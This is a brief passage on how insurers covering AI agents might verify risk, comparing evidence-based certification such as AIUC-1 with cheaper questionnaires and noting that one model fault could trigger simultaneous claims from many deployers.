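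An underwriter could close the gap by asking for evidence before it offers cover, as happens with AIUC-1, the certificate linked to insurance for AI agents. A questionnaire would be cheaper but would produce another attestation, although a company can lose its cover if it gives a seriously false answer. The deployer bears that penalty, even though it may have copied the answer in good faith from its provider's documents. An underwriter that covered many users of the same model would have more reason than any one of them to check with the provider, because a single fault could lead all of them to claim at once.
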